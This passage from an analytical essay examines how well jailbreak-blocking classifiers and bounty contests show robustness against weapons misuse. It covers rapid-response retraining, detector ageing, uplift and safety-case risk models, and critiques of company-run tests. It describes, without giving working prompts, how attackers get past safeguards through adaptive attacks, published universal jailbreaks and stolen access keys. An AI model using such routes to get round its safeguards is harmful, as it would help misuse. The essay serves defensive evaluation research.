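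After the defender saw one example of each strategy, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by 99.6% on average. For variants the defender had not seen, such as those using a different code, it fell by 93.6%. This left 0.4% of the original success rate for familiar attacks and 6.4% for the variants, or 16 times as much.

Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Averaged over both kinds of test, the trained classifier let through about 12% of attacks when it trained only on copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% when it trained on all the imitations. In a rival defence, a language model wrote text-matching patterns to catch the attacks. These patterns did well on familiar strategies but lost much more of their effect on the variants than the classifier did, presumably because they matched wording that the variants had changed.

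Software produced all of these variants using the same six strategies, so the experiment does not test what happens when somebody invents a new one. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who learn how the method works might design attacks to evade it.

Results are less encouraging when a whole technique is left out of training. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports an experiment that left out one category of jailbreak at a time, trained a classifier on the others and tested it on the missing one. The more a category differed from the rest, the less likely the classifier was to detect it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that existing filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard, blocked as few as 12% of attacks when the jailbreak was absent from their training data.

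AdaptiveGuard is a filter that looks for unfamiliar inputs and trains on them. It blocked every attack after a median of two updates. This result is useful to a company under attack, but it measures how fast the filter learns an attack it has seen, not how well it would block the next one.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a newer result that points the other way. Its defence strengthens or weakens selected components inside the language model. After training only on human-written jailbreaks, it rejected 98.3% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% after training on three types of harmful example. This is limited evidence of generalisation from human attacks, because the same defence rejected 96.4% after training on plain harmful requests with no jailbreaks, so the human-written attacks added about two points.

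The defence most likely learned to recognise harmful requests even when they are disguised. That is encouraging for constitutional classifiers, which also train on what is dangerous and not only on how people hide it. However, the evidence comes from recorded attacks that nobody adapted to the finished defence. Defences that did well against such collections have often failed badly when Nasr and colleagues or other attackers targeted them directly.

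#### How detectors age

New attacks also appear over time. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 human-written jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Retraining the detector every week on its own guesses about which new prompts were jailbreaks removed almost all of this decline. With false alarms fixed at 0.1% of harmless requests, retraining reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, and it did as well as retraining with human labels for every past example. The method works when attacks change gradually, because a detector trained on last week's jailbreaks can still recognise most of this week's.

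The retrained detector fails when an attack is completely new, so the team added a second method. The second method takes a suspected jailbreak, replaces its harmful question with other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a language model answers them. It missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained detector but caught some that the detector had missed, including strings of characters that software had optimised.

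The study probably understates how quickly a weapons classifier would age, for two reasons. The team sampled many of the jailbreaks in proportion to their votes on a sharing website, so an old template that stayed popular could appear in later months. The team also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it, whereas bounty participants are paid to get around the classifier.

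### Can a fresh campaign restore the test?

Developers could reasonably respond by training on every jailbreak they learn about and then running another campaign. They should clearly do the training, because leaving a known jailbreak working to preserve a held-out test would be irresponsible. OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of prompt injection that succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, and that attacks of this class now succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Users are safer as a result, even if the lower success rate does not predict how the model will handle the next class of attack.

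Nasr and colleagues add that developers should not tune a defence to the attacks used to evaluate it. A developer can still fix a known weakness by training on an attack, as long as they stop citing that attack as evidence of robustness to new ones.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious harm. It suits attacks that require a long series of answers, because the developer then has time to notice and respond. Anthropic's argument about novices and weapons is about this kind of attack.

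A campaign made up entirely of returning participants tests more than a replay of their old attacks would, because live attackers can respond to the new classifier. Returning experts may also guess how the developer fixed the weaknesses they reported and look for what the fix missed. But software bounties suggest that each person eventually runs out of ideas, so a lack of breaks after several campaigns may only mean that the returning participants have no new attacks to try.

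Replaying old human attacks cannot replace testing with new ones, even when the defender has never trained on the old ones. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15% to 50% of the attacks from Gray Swan's contests also worked on other models. At least half therefore failed on a model whose developer had not responded to them. A low success rate in a replay could mean that the defence is strong, or only that contestants had fitted their attacks to a different model.

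Continuous retraining makes it harder to tell which results count as held out. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter in commercial use that was automatically retrained over six rounds as new jailbreaks and kinds of harm appeared in its traffic. The paper notes that standard benchmarks do not grow when new attacks appear, and it provides test sets for six of the threats that emerged. Those threats are a held-out test for versions of the filter that came before them, but they test only whether the fix worked in versions trained on them. Anthropic's main bounty now runs continuously as well, so a report from one month may help train the classifier that people attack the next month.

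Developers could keep the test partly independent by setting aside a group of participants in each campaign and keeping their attacks out of training until after publishing that version's results. Those attacks could then go into the next version's training data, and a new group would provide the next test. This gives each version a fresh held-out set but leaves some known weaknesses open for longer. A developer could shorten the delay by fixing the most dangerous ones immediately and reporting that it had done so. The plan also needs new skilled attackers for every version.

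## What does resistance in a contest say about misuse in the real world?

In a contest, skilled people try to get answers to a short list of questions that the organiser chose. Anthropic worries mainly about novices who want a model's help over weeks or months to make a weapon. Some differences make a contest easier than a real attack, and others make it harder. The table gives a rough judgement of how each difference biases an estimate, based on contest results, of the effort a novice would need to break the classifier.

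| Difference | Contest hours compared with a novice's | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| Software grades each attempt | Too low | Large for novices, small for a trained chemist |
| The classifiers never change | Too low | Large, but only if the developer would notice the attack |
| Nobody loses their account | Too low | Depends on how easily people can open new accounts |
| The organiser describes the design | Too low | Small, since Anthropic also publishes papers about it |
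| Participants are better at jailbreaking | Too low | Large |
| Participants have to find their own jailbreak | Too high | Very large once somebody publishes one |
| The contest has a deadline | Too high | Moderate |
| Prizes are modest | Too high | Small for a lone novice, larger for a funded group |
| Participants obey the law | Too high | Unknown |
| The organiser picks the questions | Either | Potentially large |

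### Feedback, patches and account bans

Anthropic notes that the automated grader in its public challenge gave participants much quicker feedback than a real attacker would get, since a real attacker could test an answer only by following its instructions. Participants relied heavily on this feedback. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), they needed at least 40 rounds of it to pass question six. A novice who had to run an experiment for each round would probably give up. Lacking a grader would hinder better-equipped attackers less, because a chemist could recognise a bad answer by reading it and anyone could ask another AI model for a second opinion.

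Anthropic also kept the classifiers fixed during the challenge, whereas in a real deployment it could investigate users who kept triggering them and then retrain. To test how much retraining helps, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from the invited bounty by date and trained a classifier on imitations of the earlier attacks, as Peng and colleagues had done. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it an hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

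This test probably overstates the benefit of patching, because both halves came from the same group of people, who tend to repeat their techniques. The retrained classifier also wrongly blocked more graduate-level biology questions (21.5%, up from 17.9%). Patching does nothing until the developer learns of the attack, so an attacker who keeps a jailbreak private would face something much closer to the contest's frozen classifiers.

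By Anthropic's count, participants in the public challenge averaged roughly 900 messages each. A customer who sent that many requests about chemical weapons would risk losing their account. The contest hours don't include the time a banned attacker would spend getting a new account.

### Jailbreaks that a novice doesn't have to find

A real attacker can use a jailbreak that somebody else found. Anthropic considers this the most likely threat, since anyone could find a publicly known universal jailbreak with an internet search. The effort-to-break for that attacker is close to zero, however long the first discoverer worked. So the hours it takes to find a jailbreak in a contest are a better guide to how often new jailbreaks will appear than to how hard each attacker has to work.

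Anthropic forecasts that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak will be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At that upper limit, someone working on a two-month project would have six to twelve days of access. This would frustrate a novice who needs advice every time something goes wrong, but it would hardly slow down a person who could ask all their questions in an afternoon and save the answers.

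Whether the prizes are large enough depends on whose hours we count. Anthropic calculates that if a skilled red teamer needs about 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak, its top reward of $26,000 is worth $520 an hour. The 50 hours are the average for the four entrants who passed every level of the public challenge. All entrants together spent about 925 hours per pass, which makes the reward worth about $28 an hour. The second figure is more relevant to a red teamer who doesn't know in advance whether they will succeed. Anthropic says it will watch for black markets and may raise its payments if jailbreaks are worth more than it pays.

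Contests also cannot test illegal ways around the classifiers. Anthropic lets some vetted customers use its models without the real-time classifiers, and an attacker who stole one of those customers' access keys would not need a jailbreak. Anthropic monitors for leaked keys, but we cannot learn how well that works by adding more hours of red teaming.

Finally, a real attacker might keep going after reaching the score at which contestants stop. According to the safeguards report, the pass marks in the public challenge ranged from 42% to 91% of an unguarded model's average score, depending on the question. On seven of the eight questions, the passing answers averaged between 59% and 75% of the unguarded score. Anthropic takes this as a sign that jailbreaks degrade the model, but acknowledges that participants probably moved on as soon as they passed. On question two, which had the highest pass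 mark, the passing answers scored slightly better than the unguarded model's (4.8 points against 4.4). This suggests that the pass marks account for much of the apparent degradation.

### Does the universal criterion hide dangerous partial jailbreaks?

Willison objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic has since conceded part of this. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the biosecurity experts the company consulted thought AI would add to the risk mainly by helping with long processes that require repeated interactions, so the company does not design its safeguards to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts.

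In its safeguards report, Anthropic writes that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance, and that it provisionally excluded from its main analysis threats that don't involve weeks of interaction with the model. It acknowledges that someone might quickly get a useful plan from the model and then carry it out alone. It considers this less likely than a project that needs continual help, but it isn't confident about how likely it is.

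Willison and Anthropic disagree mostly about how much the missing answers matter. If a jailbreak gets answers to nine questions out of ten and the tenth answer is in a textbook, the attacker has everything a universal jailbreak would have provided. But if the tenth question concerns the one step that defeats most people, the other nine answers may be nearly useless. Anthropic's experts said that these processes often have such bottlenecks. The reverse case is more worrying for Anthropic's criterion, because a jailbreak that gets only the bottleneck answer would score one out of ten and might be the most dangerous attack in the contest.

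Counting answers treats all of these cases alike. A better score would give more weight to answers that are hard to find elsewhere, with an expert setting the weights. The universal criterion is a reasonable substitute when people outside the company can't know which questions matter and publishing the weights would give attackers a guide. But it is a poor basis for claiming that a system has no dangerous jailbreaks. The bounty reports recorded partial successes, and Anthropic paid for them, so the information Willison wanted existed but was missing from the headline result.

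### A model of a ten-step process

In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues try to estimate how much a novice could do with partial answers. They imagine a process with N steps, all of which must succeed. A step has a 95% chance of success if the model's answer is about as detailed as an unguarded model's, 50% if it is half as detailed, and 5% otherwise. The bounty's best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one.

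The chance of getting a detailed answer at all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The chance of completing the process is higher, because half-detailed answers also help. Each step succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, so all ten succeed with probability 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%. With an unguarded model, the novice's chance would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The classifiers therefore reduce the chance of success by a factor of about eight.

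The gap widens quickly with more steps. For a 50-step process, Sharma and colleagues report a reduction of five orders of magnitude (the stated probabilities give a factor of about 36,000). They call the model illustrative and point out most of its weaknesses. The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the ten-step result.

| Change | Chance of success with classifiers | Without classifiers |
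|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 60% |
| The attacker gets either detailed answers at every step (60% chance) or half-detailed ones at every step | 36% | 60% |
| The attacker can retry each failed step once, using the same answer | 34% | 98% |
| The attacker can retry each failed step once, using a new answer | 58% | 98% |
| Outside help raises the chance of success with a half-detailed answer from 50% to 80% | 31% | 60% |

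Any one of these changes cuts the classifiers' benefit from a factor of eight to less than three. The first is quite realistic, since an attack that gets one question answered will often work on the next. Retries are realistic for steps where failure is obvious and has minor consequences. They are much less realistic when a mistake poisons the person making it, or when nobody can tell that the product is bad until the end. Outside help could come from a textbook, a friend who studied chemistry or a less guarded AI model.

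Other assumptions make the classifiers look worse than they were. The 60% comes from the best of 183 active participants, who could learn which answers had passed and benefited from a grader that gave points for padding. The model also assumes that the remaining questions each got a half-detailed answer. If the chance of a detailed answer were 30%, the chance of completing all ten steps would fall to about 1%.

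The model also compares the guarded system only with an unguarded one, so it can't show how much the guarded system helps compared with having no AI. In the model, someone who got less than half the detail at every step would succeed with probability 0.05¹⁰, about one in ten trillion. If that described a novice working from books, even the guarded system would make the novice hundreds of billions of times more likely to succeed. This implausible result follows from a 5% figure that the team had to guess. A useful estimate needs a serious account of what people could do without AI.

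### From hours of red teaming to an estimate of risk

A safety case, the structured argument a developer makes for releasing a system, can connect red-teaming hours with harm from real-world misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how, using a hypothetical AI assistant.

The developer has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Red teamers then try to get the requests answered. For each person, the developer plots the time spent against the number of requests fulfilled, so people who fail also provide data. Red teamers keep their accounts when they trigger a ban, but the developer adds the time they would have needed to get a new one. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves into E(r), the time needed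 to get r requests fulfilled despite the safeguards.

An "uplift model" turns this into risk. The expected harm per year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t. Experts estimate p(t) for novices without AI and for novices with an unguarded model. Safeguards stretch the second curve. If a novice with an unguarded model makes Q requests per day and needs r of them, the work takes r/Q days. With safeguards, reaching the same point takes r/Q + E(r). The uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk with no AI assistant, and the developer releases the model only if the uplift is below a threshold it has set in advance.

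A worked example shows how much depends on E(r). Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 requests, can benefit from one answer per working day, and has a fixed chance of success after getting all 60. Suppose novices' patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 working days. These numbers are invented, but the example also uses the two estimates from Anthropic's public challenge, 50 and 925 hours, converted into eight-hour days.

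| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Total working days | Novices who last that long | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because somebody has published a jailbreak | 60 | 13.5% | None |
| 50 hours, once | 66 | 11.0% | 19% |
| 50 hours, repeated after every ten days of use because of patches | 98 | 3.9% | 71% |
| 925 hours, once | 176 | 0.3% | 98% |

Spending fifty hours on a jailbreak adds only about six days to a three-month project. A single jailbreak that nobody patches barely deters a novice who would have needed 60 days anyway. The hours matter much more if the developer patches quickly, because the novice then has to spend them again after each patch. The estimated reduction in misuse also differs greatly depending on whether we use the average time of the people who succeeded or everyone's total time divided by the number of successes. Clymer and colleagues would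 settle this by using every red teamer's curve, including those of people who never succeed, but Anthropic has not published the data this requires.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example parameters, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to use their new access, so a developer that responds within one month would act in time. They chose the one-month figure arbitrarily and say the argument fails for harms an attacker could cause within days.

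Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their model's assumptions are false, though they think a developer could make all of them cautious. The model has a fixed number of attempts at misuse per year, and the simulation assumes that a new jailbreak does not change it, but a famous jailbreak might well tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. The model also assumes that a novice gains nothing from extra requests beyond a fixed number per day, which is harder to defend for AI models that carry out long tasks after a single instruction. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but prefer it to having no model. That seems right as long as nobody treats the output as a forecast. Its main use is to show which numbers a developer would need, including the number of attempts per year, which nobody can measure well.

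#### How close are Anthropic's bounties to this design?

The safety case only works if the red teamers are at least as capable as the novices and try at least as hard. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to hire contractors with proven skill, pay them a wage plus a bonus for success, and add variety with a public bounty. Red teamers should not own shares in the company, because delaying a release could then lose them money. They should be able to use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks bought on black markets, and should keep searching for months after release. The developer should train on their attacks only through the same patching process that protects real users.

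Anthropic's bounties meet some of these conditions. Participants are mostly experienced outsiders, they earn money only if they succeed, and the main programme now runs continuously. Clymer and colleagues describe three ways to grade answers, and the bounties' grading matches the middle one, in which participants do not know the correct answer but can resubmit without a penalty. This makes the attacker's task easier than if wrong answers were penalised, as they would be in real misuse, but harder than if participants were told the correct answer in advance.

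The biggest departure is in how Anthropic reports the results. It publishes totals, averages and counts, but outsiders can't use these to work out how many requests a given person got answered after a given number of hours. The published hours also include no extra time for bans. A developer could fix both problems without changing how it runs a bounty.

### What the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to do

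The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering. It lists the safeguards it plans to use, then documents evidence that they work. It plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken a defence that was good enough at release. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient and writes down why, preferably publishing a version of that explanation.

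The Institute wants third parties to gather the evidence (it gives bounty platforms as an example) or to assess evidence the developer has gathered. A bounty run through HackerOne would qualify only in part, since Anthropic writes the questions and makes the final decision on what counts as a success.

These steps do not tell a developer how much evidence is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* acknowledges that evaluators still need metrics for safeguards and thresholds for a given level of risk, and offers the safety case as one way to derive them. Under that approach, the hours of effort required would vary between developers, depending on how dangerous the model is without safeguards, how long the process takes, and how quickly the developer can patch.

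### Did Anthropic say how many hours are enough?

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for deciding which safeguards a model needs, required red teaming to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous information consistently. The policy did not specify a number of hours or attempts.

When Anthropic applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it wrote that it was "difficult to identify a quantitative or precise target" for robustness, because nobody can estimate the chance of an AI-assisted weapons attack from real-world statistics. It instead interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way.

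The company reported the effort needed to break its safeguards as evidence. The four participants who passed the public challenge each needed at least an estimated 33 hours and averaged 50. Even after passing seven questions, participants needed at least three more hours for the eighth. These figures are useful, but they cover about 200 of the challenge's 3,700 hours.

The challenge results also come from a different system than the one Anthropic was releasing. The challenge covered chemical weapons, while the classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological ones, according to Anthropic. The safeguards report adds that the deployed classifiers were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms than the ones in the challenge, so they might be less robust. To compare the systems, Anthropic replayed successful attacks from the invited bounty. The prototype blocked 93.1% of them and the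 release candidate 98.3%. But people had written those attacks to beat the prototype, not the release candidate.

The invited bounty of May 2025 also let people attack near-final classifiers before the release. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes it as part of the work to meet the standard. The bounty and other red teaming found several jailbreaks. Most of them produced much worse answers than an unguarded model would, though quality varied. Anthropic judged that it had effective fixes for all of them, and then released the model.

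The bounty was closer to a continuous check on the classifiers than a test they had to pass before release. Finding a jailbreak did not stop the release, and Anthropic did not say what result would have. In the company's plan, the bounty supplies jailbreaks to train against and shows whether offline monitoring detects attacks that get past the classifiers. Anthropic lists continuous assessment and testing its monitoring among the aims of the current programme. If the company learns of a change that could weaken its argument, its Responsible Scaling Officer has to investigate and take appropriate action within 30 days.

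This is a sensible use of a bounty, and it fits the safety case's emphasis on fast responses. But it also makes "thousands of hours" a weaker justification for release than it sounds. The forecast that a public universal jailbreak would exist on at most one day in five to ten is a better commitment, because Anthropic or its threat-intelligence contractors could check it by counting the days. The hours figure can't fail such a check, because nobody set a minimum for it.

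In Anthropic's later research paper, Cunningham and colleagues rank their four systems by vulnerability rate, but even the lowest rate may be too high for a model of a given ability, so the paper does not fill the gap.

### What critics say about tests that companies run on themselves

Critics of self-run tests mainly object that the organiser decides what to test. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) examines whose interests red teaming protects and who defines problematic behaviour. In Anthropic's contests, the company chose the weapons, questions, pass marks and definition of a universal jailbreak. A person living near a chemical plant might care more about a jailbreak that helps a disgruntled employee with one hard step, which these contests were not designed to reward.

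Other critics accept the general method but want more realistic conditions. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a US advocacy group, commented on the US government's draft guidance about misuse. It recommended that red teams work in realistic deployment environments and that developers clearly communicate how uncertain conclusions from proxy tests are. Anthropic's bounty questions are proxies because the company avoided questions with hazardous answers. It describes many of its uncertainties, often candidly, but they appear in appendices and long reports, while the hours of testing appear in abstracts and announcements. Knight, Kritz and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, similarly urge researchers to work on realistic threats and on what real attackers might do. They work at Scale AI, which sells red teaming.

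Some outside evidence supports the critics. Experts found universal jailbreaks in a system after Anthropic's bounty had found none, and Amazon's researchers bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. These cases fit HackerOne's claim that third parties catch flaws that internal teams miss, though HackerOne earns money from such work. Incentives are also a concern. The thousands of hours of red teaming that Anthropic reported for Fable 5 include work by its own staff, and Clymer and colleagues would exclude staff who hold shares in the company.

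Self-run tests still have advantages that an outside organiser could match only with Anthropic's cooperation. The company can show participants live classifiers before release, look up the original messages to catch faked results, and fix a weakness the day somebody reports it. It can also keep dangerous questions and working jailbreaks private.

A middle course is to let the company host the test and let someone else decide what counts as failure. *AI Safety Bounties*, a 2023 report from Rethink Priorities, favoured a design in which a third party defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities and pays people who show that a model crosses them. It estimated that a trial would cost up to $500,000 and take about four months, but was not confident that bounties would remain worthwhile as models became more capable, since they could spread harmful knowledge. The same division of labour could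 work for classifiers. A government institute could choose the questions, set in advance how many jailbreaks of which kind would be too many, and publish the count afterwards. Anthropic would still run the platform and keep the attacks secret, but it could no longer decide after the contest whether the result was good enough.
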